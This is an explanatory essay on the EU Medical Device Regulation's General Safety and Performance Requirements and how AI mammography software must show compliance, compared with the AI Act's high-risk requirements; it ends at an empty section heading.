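# The EU's General Safety and Performance Requirements for medical devices as a model for regulating AI

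## What the requirements say and how EU product law uses them

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) applies to any instrument, implant, material or software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease. It covers products as different as sticking plasters, body scanners, heart valves and phone apps. Before selling such a product in the EU, the manufacturer has to meet the General Safety and Performance Requirements (GSPRs), 23 numbered requirements in Annex I of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017). They fill fewer than twenty printed pages. About two million kinds of device are on the world market, according to a World Health Organization estimate cited in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would amend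 the MDR.

The requirements can be short and still cover many products because they leave most of the technical detail to standards. The EU takes the same approach to toys, lifts and machinery, and to AI in its AI Act.

### From essential requirement to CE mark

The pattern is called the New Legislative Framework, and it starts from essential requirements, which are broad legal requirements that a product must meet. The GSPRs are essential requirements. According to the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022*, the official handbook on this body of law, such requirements set the results to achieve or the hazards to address and leave the technical solution to the manufacturer.

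The maker of an infusion pump, a machine that feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, first analyses the pump's risks and works out which requirements apply. One is GSPR 21, on devices that supply energy or substances, which requires the pump to deliver the set amount accurately enough to keep the patient safe. The law doesn't specify how accurate that is or how to test it, so the maker will normally turn to a harmonised standard. This is a European standard that one of three standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) writes at the request of the Commission, the EU's executive, which then publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. If the pump complies with the standard, the authorities must presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. Where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can adopt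 its own technical rules, known as common specifications.

The maker next carries out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing, before sale, that the product meets the legal requirements. For riskier devices, this involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the pump and may sell it throughout the EU. National authorities continue to check products after they reach the market.

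Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a device that follows them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. A maker who doesn't use them must show by other means that the device meets the requirements. The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard lists as covered, usually in an annex. Only the European edition of a standard carries it, even where the text comes from an international one. The European Commission stresses that harmonised standards never replace the binding requirements. The maker must still do its own risk analysis, since a pump, for example, may have a hazard that no standards committee thought of. If a member state or the European Parliament objects to a standard, the Commission may restrict or withdraw its reference, which limits or ends the presumption.

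### Where the pattern came from

Until the mid-1980s the European Community wrote technical detail into its legislation, which was slow because every member state had to agree. In 1979 the Court of Justice held in *Cassis de Dijon* that a member state could keep out another state's products only for failing essential requirements, so common legislation no longer needed to contain anything else. The Council (1985), which brings together national ministers, built on this ruling in a resolution on what it called the New Approach. Legislation would set the essential requirements, and standards bodies would write the technical specifications. The standards would stay voluntary, but authorities would presume that products following them met the requirements. As a safeguard, a member state could withdraw a dangerous product even if it had a certificate, but had to report whether the fault lay in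 the product, in the way the maker had applied the standard or in the standard itself.

In the resolution, the Council wanted essential requirements to be worded precisely enough to enforce. It also wanted certification bodies to be able to apply them "straight away", even if there were no standards yet.

Three directives on medical devices followed, according to *EU MDD 93/42/EEC*. One of them, Directive 93/42/EEC of 1993, set out the essential requirements for most devices. In 2008 the EU gathered the New Approach and its later additions into the New Legislative Framework, with common definitions and assessment procedures, duties for importers and distributors, and much more emphasis on policing products already on sale. The MDR replaced the 1993 directive and has applied since 26 May 2021. Under the MDR, the essential requirements became the GSPRs. Because the MDR is a regulation, they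 apply directly, without the national legislation that a directive needs. The MDR also demands stronger clinical evidence and requires closer oversight of notified bodies. BSI's *Updated guidance on implementation of EU product rules* attributes several other changes to the New Legislative Framework, including the attention to software and to a product's whole lifecycle.

The European Commission considers this technique appropriate only where legislators can separate essential requirements from technical specifications, where the products are similar enough to share requirements, and where the hazards are suited to standardisation. Medical devices already vary enough to make the second condition hard to meet, so many of the requirements in Annex I apply only to devices of a certain type or function.

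### The general requirements, GSPRs 1 to 9

Chapter I of the annex contains the most widely applicable requirements, and GSPR 1 contains most of the scheme. A device must achieve the performance its manufacturer intended and suit its intended purpose in normal use. It must also be safe and effective, which means that the benefits to the patient must justify any remaining risks and that health and safety must still be highly protected. GSPR 1 therefore allows some risk. Implanting a pacemaker requires surgery, for example, but the pacemaker passes because the untreated heart condition is worse. GSPR 1 also sets no numerical limit, such as a maximum rate of injury.

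Manufacturers largely set the standard by which their product's performance is judged. The intended purpose is the use the manufacturer declares for the product, so a manufacturer that claims less has less to prove. GSPR 3 limits this tactic by also requiring manufacturers to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

The GSPRs repeatedly require manufacturers to reduce a risk "as far as possible". Taken literally, this duty would never end, since one more guard or alarm is nearly always possible. GSPR 2, a single sentence, therefore defines the phrase for the whole annex as reducing risks as far as possible without making the benefit-risk ratio worse. Suppose the infusion pump stops whenever it detects air in the line. A more sensitive detector catches more bubbles but interrupts treatment more often. The duty ends at the point where patients would lose more from the extra interruptions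 than they would gain from catching more bubbles. The definition does not include the manufacturer's costs.

GSPR 3 requires the manufacturer to run a risk management system throughout the device's life. The manufacturer writes a plan for each device, identifies the known and foreseeable hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, and controls them. It then updates those estimates with information from production and from devices in use. If the estimates change, it may have to change the controls too.

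GSPR 4 sets the order in which to control risks:

1. eliminate or reduce them as far as possible through safe design and manufacture;
2. where appropriate, add protective measures, such as alarms, against risks that design cannot eliminate;
3. give users safety information, such as warnings, and where appropriate training.

An infusion pump might let a drug run freely into the patient when a nurse removes the line. A clamp that closes by itself belongs to the first step, an alarm to the second and a warning in the manual to the third. The manufacturer may not go straight to the manual just because a warning is cheapest. After these steps, the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, must be "judged acceptable". GSPR 4 does not specify who judges this. In practice the manufacturer does so first, and the notified body, if there is one, reviews that judgement.

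The other general requirements are more specific. GSPR 5 requires the manufacturer to reduce the risks of use error that come from the device's ergonomics and surroundings, and to consider the knowledge, training and physical condition of its users. GSPR 6 requires that a device, if maintained as instructed, not deteriorate enough during its stated lifetime to endanger anyone. GSPR 7 sets a similar requirement for transport and storage. GSPR 8 requires all known and foreseeable risks and side-effects to be weighed against the device's benefits.

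GSPR 9 sets a different test for a group of products that the MDR regulates although they have no medical purpose. Because these products have no medical benefit to weigh against their risks, they must present either no risk at all or no more than the maximum acceptable risk consistent with a high level of protection.

### Design, manufacture and information, GSPRs 10 to 23

Chapter II covers design and manufacture, hazard by hazard. GSPRs 10 to 13 address the chemicals, microbes, medicinal substances, and human or animal tissues that a device may contain or carry into the body. GSPR 14 covers a device's construction and surroundings, including harmful interactions between software and the IT systems around it. GSPR 15 covers accuracy in diagnosis and measurement, GSPR 16 radiation, and GSPR 17 programmable systems and software. GSPRs 18 and 19 deal with powered devices and powered implants,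 GSPR 20 with mechanical and thermal risks, GSPR 21 with the delivery of energy or substances, and GSPR 22 with devices for lay people. Many of these requirements will not apply to a given product. Software poses no infection risk, for example, so its maker records why GSPR 11 does not apply.

The requirements vary in detail. GSPR 15.1 requires "sufficient" accuracy but sets no figure. Under GSPR 10.4, certain devices may contain more than 0.1 per cent by weight of substances such as carcinogens only if the maker justifies their presence. The justification must cover possible alternatives and patients' exposure to the substances.

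Chapter III consists only of GSPR 23, the longest requirement. It lists 19 items for the label, 10 for sterile packaging and 28 for the instructions for use, though many apply only to some devices. The items range from the manufacturer's address to the device's intended purpose, performance and remaining risks. The instructions must be worded to fit users' training and experience so that they can understand them.

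### Outcome, process and information requirements

The official description of essential requirements as results to attain fits only part of this list. The GSPRs mix three kinds of rule.

| Kind of requirement | What the manufacturer must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Achieve a result, by whatever means | Parts within reach must not become dangerously hot in normal use (GSPR 20.6); a diagnostic device must be accurate enough for its intended purpose (GSPR 15.1) |
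| Process | Carry out an activity | Run a risk management system (GSPR 3); sterilise by validated methods (GSPR 11.5) |
| Information | Tell users or others something | State the limits of accuracy (GSPR 15.1); list the remaining risks in the instructions (GSPR 23.4) |

The table sorts the requirements only roughly. GSPR 15.1 appears twice, and some requirements prescribe a specific feature. For example, if a patient's safety depends on an external power supply, GSPR 18.3 requires the device to have an alarm for power failure, even if the manufacturer has a better solution.

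The requirements mix rules about outcomes, processes and information for good reasons. An outcome rule works well when somebody can measure the outcome, such as the temperature of a surface. Sterility is harder to check because testing a syringe for microbes spoils it, so the law covers how the maker sterilises the syringe as well as the result. GSPR 17.2 similarly covers how the maker develops software. The evidence for meeting an outcome rule is test results, for a process rule it is records, and for an information rule it is the document itself. But a device can have good records and still be bad, and a maker who has followed every prescribed process still has to satisfy GSPR 1.

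### How "state of the art" keeps the text current

Annex I does not need rewriting each time devices improve, because its requirements refer to the "state of the art". The phrase appears in GSPR 1 on acceptable risk, GSPR 4 on risk controls and GSPR 17.2 on software. The MDR does not define it. GSPRs 1 and 4 use the fuller phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art", which points to what the field accepts as good practice, not the best result any laboratory has achieved. The European Commission explains that assessors judge a product by the technical know-how at the time it goes on the market. A risk that was acceptable in 2017 because nobody knew how to remove it may therefore be unacceptable in a new product today under the same wording.

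Much of this updating happens through standards. The European standards bodies review theirs at least every five years. When a revised standard replaces an old one, the Commission normally sets a period in which both give a presumption of conformity. In 2026 it adopted new harmonised standards for medical devices and allowed five years for the change, according to RAPS's *Commission gives medtech companies 5 years to adapt to symbols standard*. Harmonised standards are nominally voluntary, but for symbols they come close to being law, because GSPR 23.1 requires any symbol a manufacturer uses to conform to harmonised standards or common specifications where these exist.

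The drawback of this flexibility is that nobody can learn from Annex I alone what it requires in a given year. The meaning of "state of the art" also depends on the field. It is fairly exact where engineers and doctors have settled on good practice, but where they have not, a manufacturer and a notified body can both invoke the term and mean different things.

### Risk classes and outside checking

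How much outside checking a device gets depends on its risk class, which is based on its intended purpose and inherent risks. The classes are I (low risk), IIa (low to medium), IIb (medium to high) and III (high). A device in any class must meet every GSPR that applies to it.

Article 52 of the MDR sets out the conformity assessment procedures. Makers of most class I devices assess conformity themselves. For some class I devices, such as those that are sterile or have a measuring function, a notified body checks only those aspects. In classes IIa and IIb the notified body audits the maker's quality management system and generally examines the technical documentation for a sample of devices, and it samples more closely in IIb. In class III it examines the documentation for every device. For certain high-risk devices an expert panel also gives an opinion on the notified body's assessment of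 the clinical evidence.

When the MDR took effect, very few notified bodies had been designated to do the outside checking. This shortage, together with stricter rules and unprepared manufacturers, threatened the supply of some devices, so the EU gave older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on their class. The European Commission counted 51 designated notified bodies by December 2025. In May 2026 the Commission also adopted an implementing regulation to make conformity assessment more predictable and consistent. MedTech Europe's industry newsletter, *MedTech Monthly May 2026* (2026), welcomed the regulation.

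Devices may soon face fewer independent checks. The Commission's 2025 proposal would tie the involvement of notified bodies more closely to a device's risk. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) records general support among the member states, though several are uneasy about the combined effect of the simplifications. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has since largely kept the proposal. In *EU-Gesundheitsausschuss lässt Chance für mehr Patientensicherheit ungenutzt*, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, objects that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members sell such checks, which is a reason to treat the warning with caution but doesn't show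 that it is wrong. Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

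## Showing that AI medical software meets the requirements

One example is a program that reads screening mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer in women without symptoms. It marks suspicious areas and gives each examination a risk score, and radiologists take both into account. Before selling the program in the EU, the maker has to define its intended purpose, determine its risk class, decide which GSPRs apply and produce evidence that it meets each one. The program must also comply with the AI Act.

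### Intended purpose and risk class

Every later step depends on the intended purpose. A maker who says the program helps radiologists find cancer needs different evidence from one who says it can clear normal mammograms by itself. Under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, the maker should take into account the medical indication, patients, part of the body, users, setting and how the device works. The notified body compares the stated purpose with the clinical evidence. It also looks at the maker's advertising, because promotional claims count towards the intended purpose under the MDR.

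Many makers describe intended use poorly. Van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues (2024), in *How AI should be used in radiology*, checked the statements of intended use for 139 CE-marked AI products against those six items. Seven statements contained all six, and 78 contained three or fewer. Only 29 named the patient population, and only 24 named the setting. These gaps matter because a model trained on one group of patients may do worse on another, and a program tested in screening may be unsafe in a clinic where most patients have symptoms. In 13 cases a disclaimer contradicted the claimed use. One product, for example, listed suspected findings on chest X-rays but carried a disclaimer that it was not for diagnostic use. Vendors supplied these statements for a public website, so notified bodies may have seen fuller versions.

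The intended purpose also determines the risk class. Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR covers software:

| Intended purpose of the software | Class |
|---|---|
| Informing decisions on diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, where a decision could cause serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention | IIb |
| The same, where a decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
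| Monitoring physiological processes | IIa, or IIb for vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger |
| Anything else | I |

The mammography program's class is open to argument. A false alarm can lead to a biopsy, which suggests class IIb, but a missed cancer can kill, which suggests class III. The maker might reply that a radiologist also examines every image, so the program's error alone rarely decides the outcome. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) searched a public register of radiology AI for class IIb products and found two mammography readers, Vara and Transpara. The EU's device database still listed Transpara in class IIa, under the old directive.

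The old directive was more lenient towards software. Under it, 52 of the 139 products that van Leeuwen and colleagues examined were in class I, for which makers generally assessed their own products. Rule 11 moved most such software to class IIa or higher, which requires assessment by a notified body. The Commission's 2025 reform proposal would reword the rule. According to Mondaq's *From complexity to clarity*, the aim is to let more software into class I, though it is unclear how much would qualify. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* predicts little change.

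### Choosing requirements and standards

Annex II of the MDR, on technical documentation, requires the maker to record which GSPRs apply, why the others don't, how the device meets each applicable one, and where the evidence is. Makers usually do this in a checklist with a row for each requirement.

Most of GSPRs 1 to 8 apply to the mammography program, though GSPR 7, on transport and storage, has little relevance to software that a hospital downloads. GSPRs 10 to 13 do not apply because the program contains no substances and does not touch anyone. Nor does GSPR 16, on radiation, which the maker of the X-ray machine must meet. GSPR 14 requires the program to work safely with that machine and with the hospital's IT systems. The program must also meet GSPR 15.1 on accuracy, GSPR 17 on software, GSPR 18.8 on unauthorised access and GSPR 23 on the label and instructions. GSPR 22 would apply only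 if lay people used the program.

A notified body will question a row marked "not applicable" without a reason, or one that cites a standard covering only part of the requirement. These faults are easy to find, and a manufacturer who leaves them in has probably not thought through the harder rows either.

Harmonised standards cover less of this checklist than one might expect. In 2021 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to revise the standards that supported the old directives and to write new ones for the MDR. Five years later the official list contained 65 references for all kinds of devices, from surgical implants to washer-disinfectors, according to MedTech Europe's *New harmonised standards for Medical Devices and In Vitro Diagnostics Regulations* (2026).

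The main software standard, IEC 62304, sets out processes for developing and maintaining medical software, with stricter demands where a failure could do more harm. Following it gave a presumption of conformity under the old directives, but as of 2025 the Commission had not listed it under the MDR. NSF's *EU Updates Harmonised Standards Under the MDR* (2026) does not name software life cycles among the subjects added in June 2026.

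Makers still follow IEC 62304, and notified bodies generally accept it as evidence of the "state of the art" that GSPR 17.2 requires. But the standard carries no presumption of conformity, so the maker has to argue that it is good enough, and the notified body may disagree. IEC 62304 also dates from 2006, with an amendment in 2015, and has no specific provisions on training data. A maker who follows it fully therefore still needs another method for the trained model, the most important part of the program.

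### Risk management and the dispute over ISO 14971

ISO 14971 describes the kind of risk management system that GSPR 3 requires. The maker of the mammography program would list at least three hazards: the program misses a cancer, it raises a false alarm, or a radiologist trusts a low score and looks less carefully. If the program does worse on images from a scanner model that was rare in its training data, the maker should follow the order in GSPR 4 and first collect more such images and retrain the model. If the problem persists, the maker can have the program reject images from that scanner and send them to two radiologists, with a warning in the manual as the last option.

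The notified body typically picks a few hazards and traces each through the file, from the risk estimate to the control to the test showing that the control works. Files that fail often have a gap in this trail. For example, the maker may have added a warning without testing whether radiologists notice it, or relied on the warning when retraining the model would have removed the problem.

Guidance in the 2007 edition of ISO 14971 allowed makers to stop reducing a risk once it was "as low as reasonably practicable", and a measure could be impracticable because it cost too much. The EU directives then in force required makers to reduce risks as far as possible and made no allowance for cost. The 2012 European edition kept the standard's main text but added annexes listing seven points on which the standard fell short of the directives. These included the economic limits on risk reduction and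 the permission to disregard negligible risks, since the directives required makers to reduce all risks.

Makers could therefore follow the whole standard and still break the law. They also complained, reasonably, that a device doesn't help patients if nobody can afford it.

The MDR resolved only part of this complaint, because the limit in GSPR 2 does not depend on cost. The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 lets manufacturers choose among several policies on risk reduction, but in the EU they must choose the one that matches GSPR 2. The Commission listed the European version of this edition in 2022.

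The point matters in practice for AI because manufacturers can always buy more training images. The maker of the mammography program may refuse to make it more sensitive on the grounds that the extra false alarms would harm more women than the extra detections would help, but not on the grounds that labelling images is expensive. Cost probably still has some influence through the "state of the art", though, since what a field accepts as good practice depends partly on what its members can afford.

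### What GSPR 17 requires of a learned model

GSPR 17, the only requirement devoted to software and programmable systems, has four short paragraphs. The European Parliament and Council wrote them for all medical software, from pacemaker code to phone apps, so they contain nothing about training data, bias or models that keep learning.

GSPR 17.1 requires the maker to design software for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. Repeatability is the easiest of these for a learned model. Once the maker freezes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the same mammogram should get the same score every time, apart from small rounding differences between computers, though that score can still be wrong. Reliability is harder. If a radiographer takes a second image of the same breast a minute later, with the woman standing slightly differently, the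 score should hardly change.

The same paragraph requires the maker to limit the consequences of a "single fault condition", an electrical engineering term for the failure of one part. For the mammography program this might be a server crash or a damaged image file, and the maker can test for both. When a learned model makes an error, however, typically no part has failed. The software runs as built but overlooks a tumour. GSPR 17.1 covers such errors only through the word "performance", so they fall mainly under GSPR 1 and GSPR 15.1.

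GSPR 17.2 requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking into account the development life cycle, risk management, information security, verification and validation. Verification checks the software against its specification, and validation checks it against the needs of its users. In conventional software, engineers write down what a function should do, program it and test whether it does so. Nobody can specify what every cancer looks like, so the behaviour of the mammography program comes from its training images and their labels. To manage the life cycle well, the maker therefore needs to control the data as closely as the code, including by recording where the images came from, who labelled them and how it kept the test images apart from the training images.

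The maker might verify the program by checking that it reads every supported image format and gives matching scores on every supported type of server. It would validate the program by running it on mammograms from hospitals that supplied no training data. The notified body can then look for well-known faults. Images of the same woman may appear in both the training and the test data, which inflates the results. All the test images may come from one manufacturer's scanners. The program may also do well on average but poorly in women with dense breasts, whose tumours are harder to see.

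GSPR 17.3 applies only to software for phones and tablets, and requires the maker to consider factors such as screen size and lighting. It would apply to the mammography program if radiologists could read its results on a tablet. GSPR 17.4 requires the maker to state the minimum hardware, network characteristics and security measures that the software needs. Together with GSPR 18.8, on protection against unauthorised access, this means the maker must secure its own program and tell the hospital what to secure. A notified body would expect to see an analysis of likely attacks, security test results and a way of delivering fixes.

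### Clinical evaluation and the Swedish mammography trial

Tests on stored images can show that the program recognises cancers, but the maker's clinical evaluation also has to address what happens when busy radiologists use it on thousands of women, which those tests can't show. For software, the evaluation usually has to establish that the program's output relates to the disease, that the program calculates it correctly, and that it is clinically useful in the intended setting. Makers of most class IIa and IIb software may rely on published studies and existing data instead of running a trial.

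The evidence on AI in mammography is unusually good. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the main results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination and supported them in detecting cancers.

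Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer got a correct negative result, so AI did not raise the rate of false alarms. The improvement in detection held across age groups and breast densities, and for invasive cancers, but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

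The trial's primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Finding more harmless tumours raises a screening method's detection rate but doesn't reduce interval cancers. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. This difference was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse if they could rule out a rise of more than 20 per cent, and it narrowly met that standard.

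If a maker's product and intended purpose match those in the trial, the trial is about as strong as clinical evidence for AI gets, but it supports only part of the checklist.

| Requirement | What the trial supports | What the maker must still show |
|---|---|---|
| GSPRs 1 and 8: performance, benefits and risks | More cancers found, with no more false alarms | Results in other populations and ways of working |
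| GSPRs 3 and 4: risk management | Real figures for estimating risks | That the maker runs the system and controls risks in the right order |
| GSPR 5: use error | Radiologists used the AI safely in routine screening | What they do when the score is wrong |
| GSPR 15.1: accuracy | Accuracy of radiologists working with AI | Accuracy of the software itself, and on other scanners |
| GSPR 17.1: repeatability, reliability, performance | Performance in use | Repeatability and behaviour after a fault |
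| GSPRs 17.2, 17.4 and 18.8: life cycle and security | Nothing | Development records, security tests and minimum IT requirements |
| GSPR 23: information for users | Figures to put in the instructions | That the instructions are complete and clear |

The evidence can easily stop matching the intended purpose. If the maker claimed that the program could read mammograms without a radiologist, the Swedish trial would not support the claim, because at least one radiologist took part in every reading. Nor would the trial support a new version of the model that performs differently from the one tested. A notified body should ask which version produced the evidence, and the maker needs to be able to answer.

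### What outsiders can see of the evidence

All of this goes into the technical documentation, which the notified body reviews but the public doesn't see, so hospitals deciding whether to buy a product depend largely on published studies. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of the 100 CE-marked AI products they examined.

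Published evidence has since become more common. A follow-up by Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), also titled *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, examined 173 products on the market in March 2023. About 114 of them, or 66 per cent, had at least one peer-reviewed paper. Among the 85 products in both surveys, the share with evidence rose from 39 to 81 per cent, so time on the market seems to have helped.

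The quality of the evidence improved less than the quantity. Only 31 per cent of the products, about 54, had a study of anything beyond technical performance and diagnostic accuracy, such as whether the software changed radiologists' judgements or patients' treatment, up from 18 per cent in 2020. Among the newer papers, 45 per cent were independent of the vendor and 16 per cent were prospective, meaning that researchers planned the study before collecting the data. Both shares were slightly lower than in the earlier papers, though the falls could be due to chance. The Swedish trial is therefore not representative of the rest of the market. AuntMinnieEurope's *Can CE-marked AI software support lung cancer screening?* reports a similar shortage of high-level clinical evidence for software that analyses lung nodules.

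Public information about how makers built their products is scarcer still. Fehr and colleagues scored 14 class IIb products on 55 questions about matters such as training data, testing and limits on use. The median score was 29.1 per cent. Vendors had published performance results for ten products, but the locations of the training data for only five. None had described how it monitored its product for bias. These scores are somewhat harsh, since the researchers spent at most ten minutes on each vendor's website and left out papers without a co-author from the vendor.

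These findings don't prove that the products broke the law. The GSPRs require makers to have evidence and to inform users, but they don't require publication in a journal. Many of the products also got their CE marks under the old directive, which had weaker requirements for clinical evidence. But the surveys show that a hospital can't treat the CE mark as a substitute for reading the studies, and that about a third of the products in 2023 had no published studies.

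### Monitoring and updates after sale

GSPR 3 requires the maker to keep its risk estimates current after the CE mark, so it needs a plan for collecting complaints, incident reports and clinical data. For class IIb and III devices, it must also write a safety report at least once a year. The notified body checks whether the maker acts on the findings. If the risk estimates have not changed since launch despite years of use, that suggests nobody is reviewing the data.

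AI software can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. If a hospital buys a new scanner or begins screening younger women, the images will differ from those the maker used to train and test the model. Radiologists will notice a jump in false alarms within weeks. Missed cancers are much harder to monitor because they may be discovered only when a woman develops symptoms, up to two years later. The maker of the mammography program would need to arrange access to screening records or a cancer registry, preferably before the first sale.

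Retraining the model may solve such a problem, but it also changes the product that the notified body assessed. Under the MDR, a maker needs the notified body's approval for changes that could affect a certified device's safety or performance. Most makers therefore freeze the model and release occasional updates. The GSPRs don't prohibit a model that keeps learning in the hospital, but its maker would struggle to show repeatability, and the clinical evidence would soon be from an earlier version of the model.

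Under the Commission's reform proposal, a maker and its notified body could agree on a predetermined change control plan (Morgan Lewis, *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations*, 2025). The plan specifies in advance which changes the maker may make and how it will test them. According to RAPS, the US Food and Drug Administration already accepts these plans, and makers have used them mostly for software. MedTech Europe also wants a clearer line between changes that need prior approval and those that don't.

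A plan for the mammography program might allow the maker to retrain the model on images from new scanners, as long as the program's intended purpose stays the same. Each new version would have to find at least as many cancers as the last on a fixed set of test images, with no more false alarms, and any version that failed would stay off the market. The weakness of this test is that if developers try dozens of versions on the same images and keep whichever scores best, the scores will rise even if the program gets no better at finding cancer. The notified body should ask who can see the test images and how often the maker replaces them.

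## How the AI Act's requirements compare, and which law should govern medical AI

The mammography program also has to comply with the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which covers AI in fields from recruitment to medicine. The Act's main requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, apply to high-risk AI systems. Medical AI is high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, that a notified body has to assess. *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025) is joint guidance from the AI Act's board and the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which brings together the member states' device authorities. It applies this test to the device classes. Software in class IIa or above is high-risk. Most class I software is not, and neither is software that a hospital makes for its own use under the MDR's exemption for in-house devices.

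The AI Act therefore depends on the MDR's risk classes. If the Commission's rewording of Rule 11 moved a program from class IIa to class I, the program would generally no longer need a notified body and would also fall outside the Act's high-risk requirements.

### Articles 9 to 15 beside the GSPRs

| Subject | AI Act | MDR | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Article 9 | GSPRs 3 and 4 | Close match on health and safety |
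| Data governance | Article 10 | No GSPR; rules on clinical evidence cover some of the data | Mostly AI Act only |
| Technical documentation | Article 11 | Annex II | Match; one file serves both laws |
| Logging | Article 12 | None | AI Act only |
| Transparency | Article 13 | GSPR 23 | Match, with more about AI in the AI Act |
| Human oversight | Article 14 | GSPR 5, on use error | Mostly AI Act only |
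| Accuracy | Article 15 | GSPRs 1 and 15.1 | Match |
| Robustness | Article 15 | GSPR 17.1 | Partial match; the AI Act adds feedback loops in systems that keep learning |
| Cybersecurity | Article 15 | GSPRs 17.2, 17.4 and 18.8 | Partial match; the AI Act adds attacks on training data and models |
| Fundamental rights | Articles 9 and 10 | None | AI Act only |
| Weighing benefits against risks | None | GSPRs 1, 2 and 8 | MDR only |
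| Clinical evaluation | None | Article 61 and Annex XIV | MDR only |

The two laws are closest on risk management. Article 9 of the AI Act requires a risk management system that runs throughout the product's life (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It puts risk controls in the same order as GSPR 4. Both laws also require that the remaining risk be judged acceptable.

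The AI Act and the GSPRs differ on when a maker may stop reducing risks. Article 9 of the Act requires makers to reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", whereas GSPR 2 requires reduction only until going further would worsen the benefit-risk ratio. Read alone, the Act's wording could lead a maker to build a program that flags nearly every mammogram, since that is feasible and would miss few cancers. Article 9 also calls for an appropriate balance between measures but, unlike GSPR 2, doesn't specify what to balance.

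Unlike the GSPRs, Article 9 of the AI Act requires the maker to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined beforehand. A maker who tests first and then decides that 82 per cent was good enough breaks this rule.

Article 10, on data, overlaps least with the GSPRs. It requires makers to manage how they collect, label and clean their data, to examine the data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and to take measures against any they find. The data must be "sufficiently representative", suited to the place and setting where people will use the system and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A maker who trained the mammography program on Swedish images would have to consider whether those images represent women in Portugal.

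Checking for bias may require data on patients' ethnicity, which EU privacy law tightly restricts. The AI Act lets makers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, extended this permission to organisations that use these systems, so a hospital could run its own check.

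Logging and human oversight mainly concern what happens after installation. Article 12 requires that the system be able to record events automatically, so that someone can later work out which version gave a woman a low score. Article 14 requires that the system be designed so that people can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, and override or stop it. GSPR 5 treats some of this as use error, but doesn't require that a person be able to intervene.

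Fundamental rights cover more than safety. Suppose a program sorts patients for routine appointments and gives one ethnic group longer waits, without harming anyone's health. The GSPRs would have little bearing on this, but it could still be discrimination, which Articles 9 and 10 of the AI Act require the maker to consider.

### Whether the AI Act has its own GSPRs

In legal form, the AI Act has an equivalent of the GSPRs, so medical AI would still be subject to safety requirements without the MDR. Articles 8 to 15 are essential requirements, and conformity assessment under the Act means showing that a system meets them. Harmonised standards can give a presumption of conformity. Article 8 also refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", the same phrase as in GSPRs 1 and 4.

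In substance the claim is partly right, because the Act contains nothing like GSPR 1. A maker can comply with Articles 9 to 15 without showing that the product benefits anyone. This makes some sense in a law that also covers software for sorting job applications, which has no equivalent of a clinical trial. But it means the Act does not require makers to show the kind of benefit tested in the Swedish mammography trial, which is the best evidence for this kind of software.

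Another gap in Article 9 is that it covers only risks that the maker can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If some cancers are invisible on a mammogram, retraining the AI will not help it detect them, so the risk of missing them arguably falls outside Article 9. That risk still counts against the device under GSPR 1.

### Applying both laws to one product

MDCG's guidance, which isn't legally binding, treats the AI Act and the MDR as complementary. A manufacturer can add the AI Act's requirements to the risk management, quality management and documentation it already has for the MDR, and needs only one technical file. The same notified body normally assesses the product against both sets of requirements in one procedure.

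Some duplication remains, because the AI Act lists at least thirteen aspects that a quality management system must cover, and the maker has to check each against its existing system. The two laws also use different terms. The MDR's "user" is the person who operates the device, here the radiologist, whereas the AI Act's "deployer" is usually the hospital. An instruction written for the radiologist may not suit the hospital, so the maker can't just replace "user" with "deployer" throughout the file.

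The bigger practical problem is that the AI Act's harmonised standards are late. CEN and CENELEC are still writing them, including one on data and bias. The European Parliament and Council gave the delay as one reason for amending the Act, because the lack of standards put a heavier burden on manufacturers than expected.

### Article 2(13) and the test of equal protection

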